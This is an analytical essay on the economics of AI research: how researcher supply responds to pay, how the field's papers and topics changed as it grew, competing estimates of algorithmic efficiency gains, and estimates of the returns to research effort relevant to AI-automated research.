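If the supply of researchers barely responds to pay, a larger research budget mostly makes existing researchers richer. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this happens to much of the US government's research spending, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists and engineers changes little when their pay rises. Using survey data on wages, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do much of the defence-related work. He concluded that, because of the higher wages, conventional estimates of how effective this spending is may be 30% to 50% too high. Private firms that receive no government money must also pay the higher wages, so they do less research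 of their own.

A journalist's account of the study, *rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained too, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. Few engineers can have changed specialty in response, because if many chemical engineers had left for aerospace, the shortage in their own field would have raised pay there too.

To see how much the supply elasticity (ε) matters, suppose companies double their total spending on AI researchers' pay. If pay per person rises by a factor of w, the number of researchers rises by a factor of w^ε, so total spending, which is pay per person times the number of researchers, rises by a factor of w^(1+ε). Setting w^(1+ε) equal to 2 gives the results below. The last column assumes a crowding exponent (λ) of 0.5 and shows the immediate gain, before progress becomes harder.

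| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers | Rise in rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 26% |

The same budget adds more than twice as many researchers when the supply elasticity is 2. Even then, doubling the budget speeds up the field's progress by only about a quarter. Money spent on computers instead of salaries needs a separate calculation.

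*Defensive Hiring*, an economics paper using US patents from 1970 to 2019, puts the response even lower. It estimates that a 1% rise in the average market value of a field's patents attracts 0.14% more inventors to that field. The estimate is 0.17% for the years up to 1995 and 0.07% for later years. If pay had the same effect as patent values, doubling the salary budget would add 9% more researchers. But most inventors are employees whose pay probably rises by much less than the value of their patents, so the response to pay itself could be considerably larger.

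The growth of AI research in industry does not fit such low elasticities well. Akcigit and colleagues count about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. Average real pay rose by about 30% between the two periods, from $120,000 to $158,000 for men and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 30% pay rise would have increased the number of researchers by about 14%, but the number rose by 140%.

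If higher pay caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be above 3. But pay and numbers also rose for scientists in industry generally, and measuring AI's growth against theirs lowers the figure to between 2 and 3. Even this is probably too high, because some of the added researchers came from universities and were already in the field. Others would have chosen AI without a pay rise because the subject had become more exciting. The calculation also covers a decade, long enough for students to finish doctorates, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a pay rise within a year or two.

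Goolsbee's argument can still hold for scientists as a whole. Even if higher pay barely changes the total number of people with the necessary training, AI is small enough to grow quickly by recruiting from physics, statistics and the rest of computing. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, AI researchers rose from about 1.3% of all publishing scientists in the early 2000s to 2.6% in 2020–21.

His argument also fits the top of the AI market much better than the middle. Pay for the top 1% more than tripled, but higher salaries cannot quickly produce more people with ten years' experience of building the largest systems. When two companies bid for the same person, the field gains no researchers and pays more for the same work. The averages above probably understate how much of the new money went to raising pay at the top, because Akcigit and colleagues average the logarithms of pay, which gives less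 weight to very high earners.

### Established researchers and newcomers

A researcher trained in an older method may count towards the stock of researchers without contributing much to the newer method. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied this problem during the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They followed 5,359 people who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, then the two leading machine-learning conferences. Most had been publishing for over a decade when AlexNet appeared.

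For each year in which a researcher published at these conferences, Bao and colleagues compared the text of the new papers with that researcher's earlier ones. They scored the similarity from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning the new work was closer to the old. About 60% of the scores after 2012 fall between 25 and 50, which they call moderate persistence. The scores only compare researchers with their own past work, so we can't use them to count how many took up deep learning.

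Researchers who had published the most changed direction the least, as did those in large or long-standing teams. They had some reason to persist, since after 2013 a persistence score ten points higher went with about 0.28 more papers a year. But it also went with citations 1.8 percentile points lower. This difference in citations was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, though it is small and less certain than the difference in output. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair still published more, but the difference in citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

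Many of the 5,359 soon stopped publishing at the two conferences. The number who published there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 in 2022. Much of the fall comes from how the group was chosen, so it is weak evidence that deep learning drove out established researchers. The group includes everyone who published in 2012, even people who only ever wrote one such paper, and nobody could join it afterwards. The people who left had mostly published little, and those who kept to their old topics were no more likely to leave than others with similar records.

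Turnover at the two conferences had always been high, and Bao and colleagues find that the share of first-time authors was not significantly higher in the first few years after 2013 than before or later.

Over the whole decade, though, newcomers came to far outnumber established researchers. NeurIPS alone accepted 2,671 papers in 2022. If each paper had four authors and each author appeared on two papers, the conference had more than 5,000 authors that year. The 841 established researchers, some of whom published only at ICML, would then make up at most a sixth of that total. Their number had fallen by 40% since 2012, while the field had grown several times over. Most newcomers must therefore have added to the number of researchers instead of replacing someone who left.

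A small part of the old group also led the change. Deep-learning researchers founded the ICLR conference in 2013. Only 65 of the old group's 5,359 members submitted papers to it that year, but they contributed to about two-thirds of submissions and 77% of accepted papers. In later years, established researchers who kept publishing at ICML and NeurIPS worked with a rising share of new co-authors. Some apparently adapted by recruiting people who knew the new methods, which would make newcomers valuable even to experienced teams.

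## What the field has produced as it grew

As newcomers made the field much larger, the number of papers rose about as fast as the number of researchers, but the range of topics stagnated or narrowed. AI models now need far less computing power to reach a given performance, though estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold.

### Papers

The number of papers rises with the number of researchers partly because research careers depend on publishing. Doctoral students usually need papers to graduate and academics need them to find jobs, so nearly everyone who joins a university research group soon publishes. Conferences do little to limit the total. NeurIPS accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of submissions, so when submissions rise by half, accepted papers rise by about half too, even if the average submission is worse.

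In Lu and colleagues' data, 5.3 million people have at least one computer-science paper, and 1.6 million of them (30%) have only one. Many of these 1.6 million were presumably students who then left research. Their papers count towards the field's output, although some are by-products of the students' training.

The number of papers per researcher is an unreliable measure of productivity because it depends on publishing customs. Suppose 100 researchers each put their names on four papers a year. With two authors per paper, they produce 200 papers. If teams grow to four authors, they produce 100, so papers per researcher halve even if everyone works just as hard and learns just as much.

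### The range of topics

As computer science has grown, its papers have become more concentrated on common topics, at least since 2017. Lu and colleagues took from each abstract the ten words that best distinguished it from other abstracts of the same year, and counted how many papers shared each keyword. They summarised the counts with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. Citations also became more unequal, and their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

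The break in 2017 appears with five, ten or fifteen keywords per abstract, although the level of the keyword measure means little because it changes with that number. The rise began well before language models were common writing tools, though many researchers now draft abstracts with them, which may make the wording more uniform.

A bigger problem is that the measure covers all of computer science, and AI's share of the papers grew in the same years. If AI papers share more vocabulary with one another than systems or theory papers do, AI's growth alone would raise the coefficient, even if AI research stayed as varied as before.

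In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) used a topic model, a program that groups papers by the words they share, to calculate several measures of diversity for AI papers from a popular preprint archive. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, and that research involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Stagnation is a weaker finding than narrowing, and the study predates the boom in large language models. Still, a field that attracts many more people without widening its range of topics must have more people working on each topic. The crowding exponent (λ) measures how much this crowding reduces the progress each researcher adds.

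A field's size may itself narrow what its researchers pay attention to. According to Lu and colleagues, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) found that attention in growing fields concentrates on an increasingly entrenched set of works. One likely reason is that reading time is limited. Someone who reads 200 papers a year sees 20% of a field that publishes 1,000 but only 2% of one that publishes 10,000, and so relies more on the papers everyone already knows. In computer science, though, the keyword measure hardly changed during almost three decades of growth before 2017. Size alone therefore can't explain the later rise, and the success of one method probably mattered more.

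### New ideas or new words

Lu and colleagues also tried to count ideas directly. They treat a noun as an idea once it appears in the titles or abstracts of at least ten computer-science papers in one year and at least ten in the next. The idea is new in the first year it passes this test and dead once it fails it three years in a row, although it can come back. By this count, the share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, then declined each time. AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer than the rest of computer science, and its lead grew with each wave.

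This method counts vocabulary, so it can overcount or undercount new ideas. It would count "Covid" as a new idea in computer science in 2020, as well as the name of any popular model or data set. It misses the methods behind "attention", "diffusion" and "prompt", because these were ordinary nouns in the field long before researchers gave them new meanings. Lu and colleagues found the same cycle when they repeated the analysis with phrases, which should catch a term like "diffusion model" but doesn't exclude names that aren't ideas.

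The fixed threshold of ten papers is also a problem because it gets easier to meet as the field grows. A noun must appear in one of every 10,000 papers in a year with 100,000 papers, but in only one of every 40,000 in a year with 400,000. Rarer words therefore pass as more people publish, even if researchers use the same vocabulary in the same proportions. Some of the surge after each breakthrough could occur only because the inflow of researchers increased the number of papers.

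Lu and colleagues also argue that the ideas from each breakthrough run out faster than those from the one before. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the surges. They fit an S-shaped curve with a declining tail to the number of active ideas, separately for the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each curve has six adjustable parameters, and the middle period has only about six yearly observations, so its curve could match almost any path.

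The latest downturn may partly reflect incomplete data. A noun counts in 2024 only if at least ten papers also use it in 2025, and Lu and colleagues downloaded their data in December 2025, probably before the catalogue had indexed all of that year's papers. They say the years since 2022 are too few for a definitive claim.

Lu and colleagues found similar waves in structural biology, one around cryo-electron microscopy in the 2010s and a smaller one after AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Cryo-electron microscopy developed in universities over several decades, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on companies setting the research agenda. But the replication counted nouns in the same way as the original study, so it can't show whether that count measures ideas.

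### Peer review

Growth also puts pressure on reviewers. Many AI conferences ask them to state how confident they are in each review. Lu and colleagues find that average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9, on a scale from 0 to 5, in 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025. They suggest that newcomers now write many of the reviews, that more papers use AI methods outside the reviewer's expertise, and that organisers struggle to match papers with experts.

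The fall is large, but the mix of conferences changed at the same time. The reviews come from 45 venues, but only ICLR is listed before 2021. NeurIPS joins in 2021, and nearly all the others, including several small workshops, join in 2023 or later. Reviewers at the venues added later may be less sure of themselves or use the scale differently. Lu and colleagues rescaled the scores within each venue and report a decline at both AI and non-AI venues, which makes this less worrying, but a trend for ICLR alone would be more convincing.

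Hostile comments dipped in 2021. Lu and colleagues credit this to NeurIPS, which moved to a public reviewing site that year and so made reviewers' language more visible. But the dip may also be explained by a change in the data, which include NeurIPS reviews only from 2021.

Some conferences have responded to the rise in submissions by requiring people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers a round while the rest submit about two. Accepted papers drifted towards the tastes of the prolific five. By a rough calculation that ignores topic matching, these five do 5% of the reviewing when everyone is equally available to review, and nearly a third when reviewing closely follows submissions.

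The simulation's result follows largely from its assumption that reviewers weigh their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a prediction.

Lower confidence among reviewers makes acceptance a less reliable sign of quality, which weakens the case for measuring progress by accepted papers. It doesn't mean that papers have become worse.

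### Whether concentration is a problem

When one method works much better than its rivals, most researchers have good reason to use it. They can share software, data and specialised chips, and an improvement by one group helps the others. A field that concentrates this way may progress faster than one that spreads its people evenly over promising and unpromising approaches.

Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry that the next breakthrough may have to combine ideas that the current method leaves out. They argue that a field can pursue its best method without abandoning the alternatives if conferences and employers reward some people for working on them.

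There is some reason to expect that researchers will pursue too few alternatives without such rewards. Klinger and colleagues explain that a researcher who keeps an unfashionable method going bears the burden, while others receive much of the benefit if it succeeds later. Neural networks are an example. Researchers introduced many of the key concepts in the 1950s and 1980s, but somebody had to keep working on them until the 2010s, when researchers had the computers and data to use them at scale.

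The gains from concentration appear within a few years as better models, but its main drawback is that some discoveries are never made. The record since 2017 therefore provides much more evidence about the gains than about the missed discoveries.

### How fast efficiency improves

To estimate algorithmic efficiency (A), researchers compare the computing power needed to train models that perform equally well but were released at different times. If a model from 2022 needed 90 units and an equally good one from 2024 needed 10, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

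*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two ways to make the estimate. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and draw a line through their computing requirements. The other is to fit a statistical model in which performance depends on computing power and date.

The first method often relies on only a few models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the computing power. A line through those two points implies that efficiency rises fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

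The statistical method needs strong assumptions. In an earlier paper, Ho assumed that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that, without this assumption, the rate of growth could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

In an early estimate for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper that Ho now questions, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 22,000-fold in total. Later forecasts of AI progress often relied on this figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of two- to sixfold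 a year from a 2024 study.

Several estimates from 2025 are higher. Ho's essay lists one of sixfold a year, from a paper he co-wrote, and one of only threefold, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Scher's is the highest, with a median estimate of 16-fold and an overall guess of 20-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. His guess includes the later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer, which most other estimates cover poorly.

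### Methods that pay off only at scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method helps small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by undoing a small modern Transformer's improvements one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements individually cut the computing power needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the type of neural network that language researchers used before the Transformer, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold.

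Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold within the range they compared. They extrapolated that the gain from the switch was about 77-fold at the computing power typical of 2017, and 352-fold for an early Transformer at the computing power typical of 2023.

A second change, now known as Chinchilla scaling, also matters more at larger scales. In 2022 researchers corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this produced a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

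Measured efficiency can therefore rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose researchers had stopped improving their methods in 2018, and companies had only trained larger and larger Transformers. Each new model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin than the last, so efficiency would have kept growing when measured against the LSTM, but not when measured against the 2018 Transformer. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year against an LSTM and not at all against a Transformer.

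These results rely on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 computing operations, while the 2023 figures assume about 10^22, some 100,000 times as many. The experiments also do not account for better data or the later stages of training. Even so, the results make it doubtful that the early threefold estimate reflects a steady stream of new inventions.

Better data may account for much of the rest. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that remains after researchers subtract the effect of computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by pairing a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from each of those years. In their small models, better data reduced the computing power needed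 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together reduced it 15-fold, or about 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied.

Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't show.

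If data matter this much, some of the credit belongs to people outside AI research. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, including payments to experts who write examples for models to learn from. A doctor or lawyer who does this work part-time improves the models but doesn't count as an AI researcher.

A sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), puts the gain from core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author, who disclaims expertise, checks the claim against nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. The author attributes about sixfold of this to cheaper hardware, eightfold to better data, and the rest to better algorithms and engineering. Excluding cheaper hardware,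 the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

Finished models also need less computing power to run than they used to. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates for training to get 2.5-fold a year. Much of the reduction probably comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

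The table compares the estimates for language models, with Tadepalli's pooled figure in the last row. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, and others reflect a researcher's judgement.

| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
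| Ho and others, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Overall guess, based on lines through similar models | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

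The experiments give lower figures than most comparisons of published models. They are more controlled, but they leave out methods that work only in large models and nearly everything after the first stage of training. A yearly gain of two- to tenfold is consistent with most of the evidence. Compounded over five years, that range becomes 32-fold to 100,000-fold.

### The capability index

AI researchers also measure progress with benchmarks, standard tests on which they can compare models. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because good models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

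score = S(k(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how quickly scores rise with capability. S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests that they did take.

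On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage growth in capability would be meaningless, but rates of improvement in different periods are still comparable.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, at 166. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

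The capability scores of individual models in Ho and colleagues' paper show the same pattern. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1.60. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 1.77, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 2.65. Capability therefore rose by about 0.15 units a year in the first interval and 0.70 in the second. The contrast is exaggerated, because GPT-4 was such a large advance that almost any period just after it would look slow.

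### Output compared with headcount

If the number of AI researchers grew by 15% to 25% a year, it rose roughly five- to twelvefold between 2012 and 2023. The number of papers kept pace with that growth, but the range of topics lagged behind.

It is unclear whether algorithmic efficiency improved faster as more people joined the field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes a constant yearly rate, so its estimate of a threefold gain per year can't reveal a change. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his team had put the gain at about 1.68-fold a year in 2020, and guessed that it had since risen to about fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he may be counting some hardware improvements twice. Even if Amodei is right, the growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) rose less than threefold in about five years, while OpenAI's staff grew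 tenfold between 2021 and 2025.

The capability index is the only one of these measures with a well-documented speed-up, and the timing doesn't clearly link that speed-up to the inflow of talent. Tadepalli reports that staff at the leading AI companies had more than doubled each year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, well before the index began to rise faster. New staff need time to become productive, so the effect may have been delayed. But the faster rise also coincides with the first reasoning models, which use more computing power on each answer. According to Ho, the early ones brought the equivalent of a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some benchmarks.

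Growth in computing power is an even more serious rival explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this growth at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. The added computing power raises the capability index directly, and also raises measured efficiency if the most important methods work better at scale.

A simple correlation can't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of computing power when both grow steadily. Suppose that for ten years the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, computing power grows fourfold a year, and efficiency grows threefold a year. Efficiency is then proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power of about 6, and also to computing power raised to a power of about 0.8. Both formulas fit the data perfectly, even though the second leaves out researchers entirely.

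Progress also attracts people, so the correlation would appear even if newcomers contributed little. AI's share of computer-science papers began rising in 2017, the year eight researchers published the Transformer. That invention accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct (again on a logarithmic scale), and people who joined after 2017 can't have helped invent it. They may well have made it usable in much larger models, but companies were also spending far more on computers in those years. Isolating the researchers' contribution would require cases where their number changed and computing power did not.

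## How much more research effort each advance takes

Growth rates alone give a rough estimate of r, the returns to research effort, but they can't separate the contribution of researchers from that of computing power. If r is 1, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, while if r is 2, effort has to rise by only 41%. Estimates of r for AI range from about 0.5 to 4, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as effort.

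### A shortcut from two growth rates

On a steady path, r is the growth rate of efficiency (g_A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (g_R), so nobody has to know λ or β to find it. This shortcut comes from taking logarithms of the idea production function and asking how each side changes over time:

rate of change of ln g_A = λg_R − βg_A

When progress is steady, the left side is zero, which leaves λ/β equal to g_A/g_R.

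Both growth rates have to be on a logarithmic scale, most easily by counting doublings per year. Efficiency that triples every year doubles about 1.58 times a year. If effort grows by 50% a year, it doubles 0.58 times, and r, the ratio of the two, is about 2.7. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.32 times, and r is about 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 29% more effort than the last in the first case and 78% more in the second.

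The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effort grows 20% a year | Effort grows 50% a year | Effort grows 2.5-fold a year | Effort grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Threefold | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tenfold | 12.6 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The results depend even more on how research effort is measured than on the disputed rate of efficiency improvement. The number of people who publish AI research probably grew by 15% to 25% a year, which is close to the first column of results. By some estimates, the staff of the leading laboratories has recently grown two- to threefold a year, which is close to the last two columns.

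Growth in research effort can reasonably be measured by counting either all AI researchers or only the staff of the leading laboratories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research worldwide, but think the vast majority are not working to improve the most capable systems. If so, the laboratories' staff is the better measure. But the laboratories also use methods published by others. OpenAI's models use the Transformer, which came from Google, so the growth of OpenAI's staff leaves out some of the research effort behind those models.

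The narrow count also mixes two periods, because it divides the long-run growth of efficiency by the recent growth of staff. The best-known estimate that efficiency triples each year covers 2012 to 2023. No laboratory's staff grew 2.5-fold a year throughout that period, which would have made it about 24,000 times as large. Mixing the periods makes r too low if efficiency now improves faster than it used to.

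### When progress is not steady

The shortcut overestimates r if progress is slowing down and underestimates it if progress is speeding up. To see how large the error can be, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ and β separately for the chess engine Stockfish.

They converted 255 readings of the engine's playing strength into efficiency, using a published rule for how much strength extra computing time adds. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's main testing platform. Because progress is uneven, they added random variation to the equation, including occasional large jumps like the one in 2020. They then searched for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely.

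The best fit has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.825. The standard error of 0.15 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12, which excludes zero but not 1. Including research effort improves the fit by an amount that would occur by chance about four times in a thousand if effort had no effect. The evidence is still modest, because including effort made the equation only slightly better at predicting the last fifth of the data.

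For Stockfish, the shortcut divides 55% annual growth in efficiency by 23% annual growth in the number of tests, which gives 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value, and Erdil and colleagues warn that errors of threefold or more are realistic. The gap follows from the equation above. With the fitted exponents, λg_R is about 0.09 and βg_A is about 0.26, so Stockfish's rate of progress should have been falling by roughly 17% a year.

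A field with a low λ and slow growth in effort takes a long time to reach a steady path. The gap between its actual and steady rates of progress closes at a rate of about λg_R. For Stockfish, the gap takes seven or eight years to halve, and the data cover only about a decade. If a laboratory's effort grows 2.5-fold a year and λ is 0.5, the gap halves in about a year and a half. The shortcut should be less misleading for the leading AI laboratories than for chess if their effort grows that fast.

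The chess result is weak evidence about head counts, because tests per day depend mostly on computing power and how many untested ideas the developers have. The developers may also run more tests when the engine is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, but found nothing suitable.

### Computer vision and the whole economy

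Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is closer to today's AI systems, but there is much less data on it. Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, which was that efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. To measure research effort, they counted authors in OpenAlex whose papers were about both computer vision and deep learning.

One figure can't determine several unknowns, so the analysis began with very wide ranges of plausible values and used the data to narrow them. The 90% range for r shrank from 0.03–37.5 to 0.82–2.42, with a central estimate of 1.44. The range for λ shrank much less, from 0.08–12.7 to 0.29–6.0, so the estimate of λ still depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

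These figures imply that the number of authors grew by nearly 90% a year, or almost 600-fold in a decade. Such fast growth was possible only because hardly anyone combined deep learning with computer vision in 2012. Many of the later authors had presumably worked on computer vision before and changed methods. Counting everyone in computer vision would have shown slower growth in effort and a higher r.

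The table gives all of Erdil and colleagues' estimates. The ranges for chess and US productivity are 95% ranges calculated from standard errors, and the others are 90% ranges.

| Technology | Measure of effort | r | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.55) | 0.48 (0.35 to 0.61) |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
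| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) |
| Programs that solve logic problems | Authors | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |
| US total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.36, if λ is above zero) | 1.33 (−0.3 to 2.9) | 5.42 (0.5 to 10.3) |

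The productivity estimate uses Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that more than 60 years of data provide only as much information as about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

As a result, the data can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean research effort has no effect. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers was an important driver of US productivity must believe it for other reasons. The data are weak evidence for an effect, but a test with the equivalent of three observations could easily miss a large one, so the result isn't evidence that there is no effect.

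AI has the same problem if efficiency and effort both grow steadily. If r is 1.2, for example, a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.42 would have the same history as one with λ = 1 and β = 0.83. But if effort suddenly doubled, the rate of progress would rise by 41% in the first field and by 100% in the second. A good estimate of r is therefore not enough to predict the immediate effect of an influx of researchers.

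### Forethought's estimate

In a report that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI systems took over the research. In their simple model, it would if r is above 1. They define r using cumulative effort, which makes no difference on a steady path.

They measure effort by the number of human researchers, and give most weight to the computer-vision estimate of about 1.4. For algorithms in general, they make a rough estimate of 4 for r, because the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems while US programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advise particular caution about this figure, since few programmers work on improving algorithms.

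Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate upwards. They think r could double because better prompting, tools and other improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly double it again. Applying both adjustments in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6, but their best guess is about 1 to 4.

The first adjustment is right only if effort on those later improvements grew no faster than effort on training. It probably grew faster, because there was little such work before large language models. In that case, counting the extra progress without the extra growth in effort makes r too high.

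All of these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. This let them run more and larger experiments, and they may also have found easy improvements each time models reached a new size. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which computing power stays fixed. They based the reduction on judgement rather than calculation, but the lower range is more relevant to the effect of adding researchers without adding computers.

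### Counting computers as well as people

A better approach is to include computing power in research effort from the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with three inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, and inference compute. Inference compute runs the AI systems that help with research, so it is in effect AI labour. The growth rate of effort is then the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending.

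Spending shares are sensible weights if companies spend their money well. If an extra $1 million spent on computers would produce more progress than the same amount spent on salaries, a company that knew this would move money from salaries to computers until extra spending on either was equally useful. At that point, 1% more of an input that takes 30% of the budget adds about 0.3% to research effort. If companies misjudge what is useful, the weights reflect their beliefs instead.

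Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, as do staff and experimental compute. They base the staff figure on estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and the compute figure on an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The share of spending on each input is unknown, but it doesn't affect the result because both inputs are assumed to grow at the same rate. Research effort therefore also triples each year, matching the growth in efficiency, so r is about 1.

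They don't give a range for r, but they list other possible inputs. They cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the same share applies to research spending and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, changing staff growth from threefold to twofold moves r only from 0.95 to 1.07. The efficiency figure matters much more. With a tenfold yearly gain, which is Ho's best guess and one of the alternatives they list, r would be between 2.0 and 2.2. With the 2.5-fold gain they cite from Gundlach and colleagues for the largest models, r would be between 0.8 and 0.9.

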